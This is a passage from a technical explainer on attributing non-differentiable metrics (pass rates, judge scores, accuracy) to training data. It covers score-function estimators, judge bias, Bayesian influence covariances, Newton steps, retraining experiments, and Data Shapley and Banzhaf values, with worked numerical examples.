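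A common shortcut is to use the mean of a prompt's k scores as the baseline for each of them. Because that mean includes the score being adjusted, the shortcut multiplies the average estimate by (k − 1)/k. This is harmless when k is the same for all prompts, and leaving each output's own score out of its baseline avoids it.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also takes the other shortcut, which matters more. It divides each adjusted score by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, a step taken from GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. For pass-or-fail scores the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with many samples the division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 2 when p is 0.5 and by 10 when p is 0.01. The result is the gradient of Σ 2 arcsin(√p) rather than of the pass rate. This surrogate gives extra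 weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

### Sampling is not greedy decoding

The estimator targets the expected score of sampled outputs. Many benchmarks instead use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token. In the example, greedy decoding always fails because failing has a probability of 0.8. Training data that raised p from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the expected score but leave the greedy score at zero.

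When a prompt has two possible answers, the expected score is the probability of the right one, so the estimator is a noisy version of the probability surrogate and weights test items the same way. It is still a surrogate when used to explain greedy accuracy.

Sampling at a lower temperature T brings the target closer to greedy accuracy but requires many more samples. In the example, the pass probability becomes σ(θ/T), the same curve as a sigmoid surrogate with that temperature. At T = 0.25 this probability is only 1/257, so it takes about 257 samples on average to find one pass. The gradient also falls to 0.016, a tenth of its former size, and it disappears as T approaches zero.

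Some metrics are functions of the sampled pass rate p. For example, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. For k = 10, this factor is 9.1 when p is 0.01, but only 0.02 when p is 0.5. Data that help with nearly hopeless problems can therefore matter a lot for pass@10 and very little for the average pass rate, so an attribution for one metric is not valid for the other.

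### Tasks that the model always fails

Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate because E[∇log π] = 0. For the same reason, the gradient is zero when all outputs get the same score c, since ∇J = c E[∇log π] = 0. A task that the model always fails or always passes therefore gives no gradient signal about the expected score. The estimator is correct in these cases, because the expected score is flat there.

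The model may have a small chance of success that the samples miss. If it passes with probability 0.001, eight samples will all fail more than 99% of the time. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, since a training prompt gets a gradient of zero if the base model's samples for it were all right or all wrong.

When all the samples fail, subtracting a fixed positive baseline keeps the estimate from being exactly zero, but it rarely helps. The estimate then gives credit to training data that make those particular failures less likely. This was right in the two-output example, because a pass was the only alternative, but a language model that becomes less likely to write one wrong answer will mostly write other wrong answers instead.

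The same caution applies to scores of 1 and −1, which Agia and colleagues use for a robot's successes and failures. They say an advantage of their method is that it doesn't need to observe both successes and failures. The formula returns non-zero influences even when all the rollouts fail, but if success is very rare, these influences are almost entirely sampling noise.

Loss on a reference answer still has a gradient on such tasks, though it measures a different quantity. Partial credit, such as the share of unit tests a program passes, gives the samples different scores more often, but it also replaces the metric.

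### Noisy and biased judges

A judge model may give the same essay different marks on different days. If the errors in its marks average zero for every output and are independent of one another, they don't change the average estimate, but they add variance equal to their own variance times E[‖∇log π‖²]. In the example with a baseline of 0.2, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the estimate's standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.31, so it takes about 1.7 times as many samples to reach the same precision. Sampling more outputs reduces all of the variance, while judging each output several times reduces only the part due to the judge's errors.

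If a judge mistakes 10% of passes for fails and 10% of fails for passes, the difference between their average scores drops from 1 to 0.8, and the gradient shrinks in the same proportion. This doesn't change the ranking of training data if the error rate is the same for every prompt. But if the judge is less reliable on hard prompts, those prompts will count for less than they should.

Consistent bias is a more serious problem. Suppose the judge's mark is the true quality r(y) plus a bias b(y) that depends on the output, such as a bonus for long answers. The estimator then targets

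∇E[r(y)] + ∇E[b(y)],

and training data that make answers longer get credit as if they made them better. More samples only make the wrong answer more precise.

Suppose the model writes a long answer half the time, whether or not it is right, and the judge adds 0.1 to the score of long answers. A second parameter controls the probability of a long answer, also through a sigmoid. One batch of training data raises this length parameter by 1 and has no effect on correctness. Another raises θ by 0.1 and has no effect on length. The first gets a credit of 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025, and the second gets 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016. The batch that only makes answers longer therefore ranks above the one that makes them correct more often.

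If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, the bonus does no harm, because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient of the expected score. The bonus can differ between prompts. Harmful biases favour some answers over others to the same prompt, for example by rewarding length, formatting, flattery or a confident tone.

If a judge may favor a measurable feature of answers, such as length, the same samples can test for that bias. The calculation is repeated with the same log-probability gradients, but with each answer's length in place of the judge's score. This shows which training examples affect length. If these examples also get the most credit under the judge, a preference for length may explain the ranking. The overlap doesn't prove this, because longer answers may also be better.

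There is little evidence on how much imperfect scores distort attributions. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which attributes a language model's progress in reinforcement learning, acknowledges that noisy or poor validation examples can make its influence estimates less accurate. Wrong scores in the training data can also affect attributions, because in reinforcement learning scores determine the training gradients. Hu and colleagues found that the training records that did the most harm to agents learning simple games tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates (an advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour). In a grid-crossing game, where they checked the estimates against repeated simulations, the estimates for many of the harmful records had the wrong sign.

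### Reusing old samples

Sampling is often the slowest step. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that generating a batch of 128 responses of up to 8,192 tokens took 320 seconds, while a forward and backward pass on a batch of the same size took 36 seconds. One way to reduce sampling time is to save a set of scored outputs and reuse them after the model has changed.

Old samples come from the wrong distribution. If an earlier model wrote output y with probability β(y|x), an importance weight corrects for the difference:

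∇J = E[(π(y|x) / β(y|x)) r(y) ∇log π(y|x)], where y now comes from the old model.

An output gets more weight if the current model is more likely to write it than the old model was. The old model must have had some chance of writing every output that the current model could write and that has a nonzero score.

Suppose the old model in the example had a pass probability of 0.05, and the current one has 0.2. Without weights or a baseline, the average estimate from old samples is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, a quarter of the true gradient. Giving each pass a weight of 0.2/0.05 = 4 restores the average to 0.16, but the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is 0.70, compared with 0.32 for a sample from the current model, so it takes nearly five old samples to match the precision of one new sample.

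Long outputs make this much worse, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, which is a modest change for one token. After 1,000 tokens the average weight is still 1, but a typical weight is about 0.007, and a few outputs have very large weights. By the usual measure of effective sample size, about 21,000 old samples are equivalent to one new sample. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* describes the same effect in general terms.

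Zhu and colleagues avoid these products by weighting each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. This greatly reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because it ignores how the change in the model affects which earlier tokens are sampled. The bias should be small if the two models are close. To check, they compared gradients from old and new samples on 50 maths problems after 200 training steps. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.6 for 40 of the 50 problems. But when they ranked the problems by gradient similarity, the rankings from old and new samples shared only 28.8% of their top tenth.

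Attribution depends on such rankings, so the second number matters more, and it is low. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the new gradients, which were also estimated from a limited number of samples. Still, a gradient that points in roughly the right direction can evidently rank quite different training examples highest.

### Differentiating through a reward model

When the scorer is a reward model whose weights are available, another option is a continuous relaxation, which replaces the discrete choice of one token at each step with an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The reward model takes these averaged vectors as input, so ordinary backpropagation can run from the reward to the language model's parameters.

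Methods that differentiate along the path from parameters to score have the advantage of using the slope of the reward as well as its value. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that score-function estimators tend to have much higher variance than these methods. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* finds the same order for simple quadratic functions, but finds that it can reverse when the function being averaged has sharp peaks.

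For text, the lower variance comes with a bias, because the reward model scores mixtures of tokens, which aren't real text. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, represented by −1 and 1, with a reward equal to the square of the input. Both tokens have a reward of 1, so the expected reward is constant and its gradient is zero. But if the second token has probability σ(θ) = 0.2, the mixture is −0.6, its reward is 0.36, and the slope with respect to θ is −0.38. The relaxation would therefore credit any training data that made the model more certain of the first token, even though both tokens have the same reward. The score-function estimator with a baseline of 1 gives exactly zero on every sample.

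Real reward models are far more complicated, and the size of this bias has to be measured for them. Relaxation also requires a reward model that accepts the language model's token blends, which is simplest when the two share a vocabulary. It doesn't work with unit tests, human raters or closed judges.

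## Theory of estimates that need only the metric's value

The score-function estimator never differentiates the scorer, but it needs an expected score that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it doesn't work for scores under greedy decoding. Two other approaches need only the metric's value. The first checks, across many models close to the trained one, whether the metric tends to be better in those that fit a given training example well. The second estimates what the parameters would have been without the example and scores the model with those parameters.

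### A covariance instead of a gradient

Give each training example zᵢ a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters:

p(θ) = q(θ) exp(−Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)) / Z.

Here q is a fixed starting distribution and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Parameters with a low training loss are more probable. If the losses are negative log-likelihoods, p is the Bayesian posterior. The average of a measurement m under this distribution is

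E[m] = (1/Z) ∫ m(θ) q(θ) exp(−Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)) dθ.

Now differentiate with respect to wᵢ. The exponential contributes a factor of −ℓ(zᵢ, θ), which gives −E[m ℓᵢ]. Z also depends on wᵢ, with dZ/dwᵢ = −Z E[ℓᵢ], and this adds E[m] E[ℓᵢ]. The total is

dE[m]/dwᵢ = −(E[m ℓᵢ] − E[m] E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(m, ℓᵢ).

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this covariance as an attribution score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models and explains it as a reweighting of sampled models. Giving a training example more weight makes the models that fit it well count for more in the average of m. The average rises if those models also tend to have higher m, and stays the same if fit and m are uncorrelated.

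The derivative acts only on the weights, so m can have steps or come from a judge that nobody can differentiate. For the spam filter from the first section, with its eight messages and a flat q, p is a normal distribution with mean 0.625 and standard deviation 0.354, and about 53% of draws are above the threshold of 0.6. The covariance between accuracy and the loss on a spam message is −0.055, so the formula predicts that deleting that message lowers average accuracy by 0.055. Recomputing the distribution from the other seven messages gives a drop of 0.058, whereas the ordinary influence function gave zero.

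However, this explains the average accuracy of filters drawn from a distribution, which is 53%, whereas the trained filter's accuracy is 100%. A narrower distribution would represent the trained filter better, but with a standard deviation of 0.005 the threshold is five standard deviations away, so practically no draw would cross it and the estimated covariance would be zero. The width of the distribution therefore plays the same role as the temperature of a sigmoid surrogate. The advantage over a sigmoid is that this method doesn't require a margin, which essays and judge scores don't have.

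### Sampling near the trained weights

Sampling from the full distribution is impractical for a neural network. Kreer and colleagues replace q with a bell curve centred on the trained weights θ̂, so that the samples stay nearby. They draw them by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at θ̂.
2. Record the loss on every training example to be scored, and the measurement.
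3. Compute the average loss gradient g on a random batch, and update θ ← θ − (ε/2)[nβ g + γ(θ − θ̂)] + noise, where the noise on each parameter has variance ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually in several independent chains.
5. Compute the covariance between the measurement and each training example's loss over all the recorded draws.

The step size is ε, nβ sets how strongly the training loss confines the samples, and γ sets how strongly they are pulled towards θ̂. In directions where the loss is flat, each parameter has a standard deviation of about 1/√γ, or 0.01 when γ is 10,000. The settings varied a lot between experiments.

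| Experiment by Kreer and colleagues | Chains × draws | ε | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10, retraining test | 4 × 100 | 0.00001 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Pythia-14M language model, retraining test | 4 × 300 | 0.000002 | 800 | 50,000 |
| Larger Pythia models, timing test | 4 × 500 | 0.000005 | 30 | 300 |

These settings define the distribution whose average the method explains. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose them and warn that the usual guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks.

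For an image classifier, using accuracy instead of loss takes almost no extra compute, because the forward pass that gives the test losses also gives the predicted classes. Generated text takes much more. With 2,000 draws and 500 test prompts, even one answer per prompt and draw means generating and judging a million answers, whereas the score-function estimator would need 5,000 at ten per prompt. The same million answers can be used for all training examples, but each draw also requires computing the loss on every training example to be scored, which amounts to 2,000 passes through that data. One answer per prompt at each draw is enough in principle, because random errors in the metric's value don't bias the covariance if they average zero at each draw.

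The number of draws also limits which effects are detectable. With N independent draws, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.022 for 2,000 draws. Successive draws from a chain are not independent, so the error can be larger. A single example in a large training set may well have a correlation with accuracy weaker than 0.022.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses correlations instead of covariances for language models because they were more stable. A correlation divides each training example's score by the standard deviation of that example's loss, which can change the ranking of examples.

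The method's mathematics covers accuracy and judge scores, but Kreer and colleagues tested it only on losses. On CIFAR-10 its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, though both varied substantially with the random seed. For the fine-tuned Pythia-14M it reached 0.11 after a wide search over settings, against 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain product of gradients. Their LDS formula, as written, ranks test examples within each retrained model, whereas Park and colleagues rank the retrained models for each test example, so these values may not be comparable with other LDS results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also uses the loss on a target query. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the method's formula for any measurement.

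### An ensemble of perturbed models

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, get their nearby models by fine-tuning. They train K copies of a model θ₀, each on a random subset of the data and with a slightly altered loss for each example:

ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − 2ξᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ξᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. On average 2ξᵢ is 1, and the second term then cancels the slope of the loss at θ₀, so the model has no reason to move. In any one copy the cancellation is imperfect, and the copy settles at

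θ₀ + H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (2ξᵢ − 1) ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ₀).

Under standard assumptions, the covariance of the copies' parameters is then proportional to H⁻¹. The covariance between a training loss and a test loss across the copies therefore approximates the influence function, up to a constant factor. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues use the correlation instead, which worked better.

A metric could replace the test loss here too, with a minus sign so that positive scores mark helpful data. This would take only K evaluations of the metric, and a new metric would need no new training. But the compute needed for fine-tuning limits K, and with 100 copies the correlation has a standard error of about 0.1.

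Pan and colleagues computed all their scores from losses or margins, but used accuracy to check the results. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 maths examples, they took 2,000 test problems that the model solved, removed the 500 to 3,000 training examples their method ranked highest, and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the examples chosen by LoGra, a method based on compressed gradients. In a similar test on instruction following, *DAUNCE* was slightly behind LoGra when 5,000 examples were removed and ahead when more were removed. These trials support using loss as a surrogate for accuracy, but they did not test covariances computed with accuracy itself.

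### Scoring the model at estimated parameters

The other approach is the plug-in step from the first section, which adds the predicted parameter shift to θ̂, runs the metric on the resulting model, and subtracts the original score. It detected the spam filter's flipped answer because it moves θ to 0.578, past the threshold, while the derivative describes only an infinitesimal change. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) describes cross-validation and fairness audits the same way, as a chosen metric evaluated at the parameters for reweighted data.

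The predicted accuracy depends on which side of the filter's threshold the estimate of θ falls. Suppose the threshold were 0.575. Retraining gives θ = 0.571, so the filter would miss the message. The estimate of 0.578 is only 0.007 too high, but it would leave the predicted accuracy at 1.

The error arises because the influence function uses the Hessian for all eight messages, although only seven remain. A Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data, which is 7 instead of 8, so the shift is −0.375/7 and the estimate is exactly 0.571. The step is exact here only because the loss is quadratic, but *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as much more accurate than the influence function in general. However, each new set of removed examples requires another matrix inversion, and the effects of single examples no longer add up to the effect of a group. *Newfluence* (2025) puts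 Newton estimates for single deletions into the definition of true influence.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that when k randomly chosen examples are removed from a training set of n, the Newton step's typical error in the parameters is proportional to kd/n², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of model parameters. For the worst choice of k examples, the error is proportional to (kd + k²)/n².

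The size of the shift is especially hard to estimate for large networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that approximate Hessians often give changes that correlate well with the true ones but are wrong by a large factor. The LDS doesn't detect this error because it compares only rankings, but the error can change the result of re-scoring. If a test item has a margin of 0.3 and a removal would lower it by 0.4, an estimate of half that size wrongly implies that the answer stays correct. The paper's remedy is to rescale the approximate Hessian to match exact Hessian-vector products as closely as possible, which requires no retraining.

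Re-scoring also needs a separate evaluation for each removal, so it is better suited to comparing a few large groups, such as data sources, than to ranking a million individual examples.

### How many examples decide a conclusion

One can also choose a specific change in the result and look for the smallest set of examples whose removal would cause it. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) does this for economics. A regression's conclusion, such as "the policy raised incomes", is discrete, but it depends on whether a smooth quantity is above or below a threshold. The quantity is the coefficient for the sign of an effect, and an end of the confidence interval for statistical significance.

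Trying every set of 4 observations out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. The method instead computes each observation's influence on the smooth quantity, sorts the observations by influence, and adds up the predicted effects of removing them until the total crosses the threshold. It then reruns the analysis once without the chosen set. If the conclusion changes, this proves that it is fragile, however accurate the approximation was, but if it doesn't, removing another set might still change it.

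In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single household out of 16,500 flipped the sign of the average effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample flipped the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. Other results held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Broderick and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to effects that are small relative to the noise in the data, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, notes that the approximation works best when the removed set is small.

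*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) applies nearly the same procedure to single predictions of text classifiers. The method estimates each training example's effect on the predicted probability and selects examples to remove until their summed effects would move the probability across the classification threshold. A second version re-estimates the parameters after the removal and searches for a smaller set within the first. Yang, Jain and Wallace then retrained without the set to see whether the prediction flipped. For classifiers using either word counts or features from the BERT language model, the table gives the share of test examples for which the second version found a set and the share for which retraining confirmed the flip.

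| Task | Word counts: found | Confirmed | BERT features: found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 53% | 44% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 99% | 91% | 90% | 68% |

These sets averaged between 134 and 569 examples, but a few dozen were enough for many predictions, including some the model made with confidence. In one case, removing a single negative review reversed the model's prediction about a film.

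This tests a discrete outcome directly, and the estimates were mostly correct. They were worst for tweets with BERT features, where about a quarter of the predicted flips did not happen. But every model was a regularised logistic regression, for which influence estimates are most reliable. The same limit applies to *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), which found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction of a binary classifier with a convex loss.

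Accuracy on a test set has one threshold per item, so sorting the training examples once is no longer enough. The best set of examples to remove for flipping one item may have no effect on another, so a search has to cover both which items to flip and which examples to remove.

### The distribution over training runs

Re-scoring a single model gives a yes or no for each test item, but a model trained with another seed might give a different answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as a draw from a distribution of models and ask how removing data shifts the distribution of a measurement. The shift can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to become the other.

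This view suits accuracy, because the share of seeds that get an item right can change gradually even though each model is either right or wrong. Suppose an item's margin varies across seeds with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing training data lowers it by 0.05 in every model. The share of models that are right then falls from about 66% to 62%. A shift that small probably wouldn't change whether any one model is right, but it would flip about four models out of 100.

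Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the new distribution without retraining by taking models trained with different seeds and shifting each model's parameters by their estimated response to the removal. For measurements, they use a linear approximation with the gradient of m, which would give zero for accuracy. Running the metric on each shifted model avoids this problem but requires one evaluation per seed for each removal.

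The shifts come from differentiating through training or, with less compute, from influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two agree after long enough training, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires training to converge to a local minimum fast enough, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex. The predictions may not hold for each individual seed, because a small change in the data can lead a run to a quite different solution.

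Averaging over seeds made a large difference in an experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Researchers removed one of four training examples at a time and retrained with 500 seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual models but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. Changes in variance were harder to predict, and only differentiation through training captured them in the settings the researchers tested.

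The target was the network's numerical output in the concrete experiment and a loss in the image-generator experiment. In a third experiment, they predicted removing which 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images would lower validation loss the most, and then removed those images. Averaging the predictions over ten seeds raised test accuracy more than using one seed at a time. They again used accuracy only to check the predictions, so these experiments don't show whether shifted models would predict changes in accuracy if scored on it directly.

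## Retraining experiments that take the metric itself as the target

Researchers with enough compute to retrain can train many models on different subsets of the data, score each one with the metric, and compare the scores. They don't need a surrogate, a gradient estimate or an estimate of the parameters. Retraining noise makes small effects hard to detect without many runs. The noise also helps, because averaging over it turns the step in accuracy into a smooth curve.

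### How averaging over runs smooths a step

Take one test item, train on the same data with many seeds, and suppose that the item's margin across runs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A run gets the item right if the margin is above zero. If Z is a standard normal variable, the share of runs that are right is

P(correct) = P(μ + sZ > 0) = Φ(μ/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of Z. Its slope with respect to the mean margin is

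dP/dμ = φ(μ/s)/s,

where φ is the bell curve itself. This slope is positive everywhere. The table uses s = 0.5.

| Mean margin μ | Runs that are right | Slope | Effect of lowering μ by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.48 | −2.5 points |
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.11 | −0.6 points |
| 2 | 99.997% | 0.0003 | −0.002 points |

Changes in the margin therefore matter most for items that some runs get right and others get wrong. A sigmoid surrogate with a temperature of about 0.6s would weight the items in nearly the same way. Here, though, the training procedure determines s, so nobody has to choose it, and the smooth curve is the expected value of the metric itself.

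Training data can also affect accuracy through the spread of the margin, s. If removing some examples leaves the mean margin, μ, at 0.5 but raises s from 0.5 to 0.6, the share of correct runs falls from 84% to 80%. Attribution for the mean margin would not detect this drop.

### How many runs a small effect takes

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and deleting some data lowers it by 0.1 points. With n runs on the full data and n runs without the deleted part, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). To bring this down to 0.05 points,

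n = 2 × (0.5/0.05)² = 200.

Measuring one deletion this way takes 400 runs, and the effect is still only twice its standard error. A conventional test at the 5% level would miss an effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 780 runs, or 390 per arm.

All deletions can share the same full-data runs. With very many of these shared runs, each deletion needs only 100 runs of its own, but that still adds up to five million runs for a training set of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) also estimate that the direct approach would take millions of runs for a dataset of this size, even to estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, each example's effect on the chance that the model gets a single item right.

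Results from too few runs are mostly noise. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued 20 CIFAR-10 images by how much deleting each one changed held-out accuracy, and repeated this with five seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from initialisation and batch composition was often larger than the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting attributions only for pairs of training and test examples whose relationship is consistent despite this noise, and found few such pairs.

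Removing examples in groups reduces the number of runs needed. If ten examples each raise the metric by 0.1 points and their effects add up, removing all ten lowers it by a full point. Two runs per arm then measure the effect with the same relative precision as 200 runs per arm give for one example. The result doesn't show how much each of the ten contributed.

Using the same seeds in both arms can also reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs per arm is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut it from 200 to 20. Averaging over many shared seeds still measures the effect on the training procedure, not just on one seed. But if small changes in the data often lead runs with the same seed to quite different solutions, ρ is close to zero and pairing barely reduces the number of runs.

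Two runs are enough with one fixed seed, but the result may not hold for other seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom call this "single-model" data attribution. For accuracy, fixing the seed also brings back the jumps that averaging over seeds had smoothed.

### Reusing random subsets

The largest saving comes from using every trained model to estimate the effects of all the training examples at once. Feldman and Zhang trained each of their models on a random 70% of the training set. For each pair of a training example and a test item, they then computed

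share of models that are right on the item, among those trained with the example − the same share among those trained without it.

The experiments used 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and 1,200 are not, so the estimated change in the chance of a right answer has a standard error of at most about 1.7 percentage points. Most pairs of training and test examples probably have much smaller effects, so the method can detect only unusually strong ones.

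The estimate also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out, because it averages an example's effect over random subsets instead of deleting the example from the full set. This helps with near-duplicates, whose influence leave-one-out can miss. Suppose the model gets a test item right only if its training data includes at least one of two near copies. A random 70% subset lacks the other copy about 30% of the time, so each copy gets an influence of about 0.3. Nearly all the influences above 0.4 that Feldman and Zhang found were between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

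They were testing a theory that networks memorise unusual training examples because this helps with similar unusual test items. They looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example was memorised and including it in training raised the chance of a right answer on the test example by at least 0.15. They counted a training example as memorised if including it raised the chance of a right answer on that example itself by at least 0.25. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images in these pairs, 774 were paired with only one training image. When they searched CIFAR-100 twice, with a separate 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs from one search also appeared in the other.

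Next, they trained 100 new models on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 without the training images in the pairs, which made up at most 2% of the set. Removing those images lowered average accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. This is strong evidence that the estimates reflected real effects on accuracy, since the new runs weren't used to choose the images. The standard deviation between runs was under 0.3 points, so even one run of each kind would probably have revealed the drop.

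The effect of a single image on accuracy over the whole test set is much harder to measure. The 2.54 points average roughly 0.003 points per removed image. The 4,000 models trained on random subsets varied in accuracy by about 0.3 points, so an estimate of one image's effect would have a standard error of about 0.01 points, more than three times the effect itself. Such effects can be detected on individual test items because each image helps with very few of them.

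Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised training examples, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The other layers had already learned from the examples that the experiment was supposed to leave out.

### Datamodels as regressions

Datamodels start from the same kind of runs. For one test image, Ilyas and colleagues predict the outcome of training on a subset S as

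θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S,

and choose the weights θᵢ by least squares. If the regression included only one training example, its weight would equal the difference of averages that Feldman and Zhang compute. Fitting all the weights together can separate an example's effect from those of the other examples that happened to be in the same subsets. A penalty sets many of the weights to zero, on the assumption that few training images matter for any one test image. This penalty was important: without it, a regression on 300,000 models predicted new outcomes worse than a regression with the penalty on 10,000.

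Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, each on a random half of the training images, and several times as many on other fractions. They predicted the margin, which suits linear regression better than correctness does. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted margins and the average margins of 100 retrained models was above 0.99. One of their experiments did test correctness, by checking whether classifications changed from right to wrong.

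One experiment estimated, for each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the average margin negative. If margins are normally distributed across seeds, a negative average means that fewer than half of the runs classify the image correctly. The estimated set had 250 images or fewer, out of 50,000, for about half of the test images, and fewer than 40 for a fifth of them. Retraining without the estimated sets confirmed the change for over 90% of the test images. The best of the alternative methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed over 600 removals to reach the same fifth of the test images. In this experiment, attributions for the margin were a good guide to whether individual images would be classified correctly.

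### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Ranking training data by their effect on accuracy over a whole validation set is an older idea. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed Data Shapley, which applies a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a reward among players. Here the players are training examples and the reward is the trained model's score V, which can be any performance measure. The value of example i is

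φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) over all sets S of k − 1 other examples],

where k runs from 1 to n. To estimate it, they put the training examples in random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and credit the example with the change in score. Once the score is close to that of the full data, they stop and treat the remaining changes as zero. They then repeat this with new random orders and average the credits.

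Shapley values are additive, so a training example's value for accuracy is the average of its values for correctness on each test item. Every item therefore gets equal weight, unlike with loss, where unequal weighting can lead to a different ranking of the training data.

Ghorbani and Zou trained logistic regressions to predict breast and skin cancer, each from the records of 1,000 people in the UK Biobank. Accuracy on held-out patients improved when they removed people from the training data starting with the lowest values, and fell when they started with the highest. They also valued whole health centres, and for colon cancer the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, possibly because age, the best predictor elsewhere, did not differ there between people with and without a diagnosis.

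Wang and Jia note that most of this early work used logistic regression, trained without randomness. With neural networks, Shapley values proved almost as unstable as leave-one-out scores. In the experiment with 20 CIFAR-10 images, the rank correlation between seeds was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia proposed. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value averages the change in score over all subsets equally. Most subsets contain about half the data, so very small and nearly complete subsets have little effect on the Banzhaf value.

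With the Banzhaf value, every trained model can also be reused for every example. The value can be estimated by training models on random subsets that include each example with probability one half, then comparing the average score of models trained with and without that example. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, 400 runs give a standard error of 0.05 points for every example at once, whereas the direct approach needed 400 runs for a single deletion. Feldman and Zhang's estimate, which uses subsets of half the data, is much closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value, although they describe it as close to Shapley.

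A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. Wang and Jia gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf values had an F1 score of 0.22, which here means that about 22% of the flagged images were mislabelled. Shapley values scored 0.15, and random flagging would score about 0.10. Banzhaf values had the best score on six of 13 datasets. They did better when used to set how often each example appeared in training. The resulting accuracy was the highest or tied for highest on 11 of the 13 datasets, and 0.1 to 3.3 points above training with equal weights.

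### Whether Shapley values beat random selection

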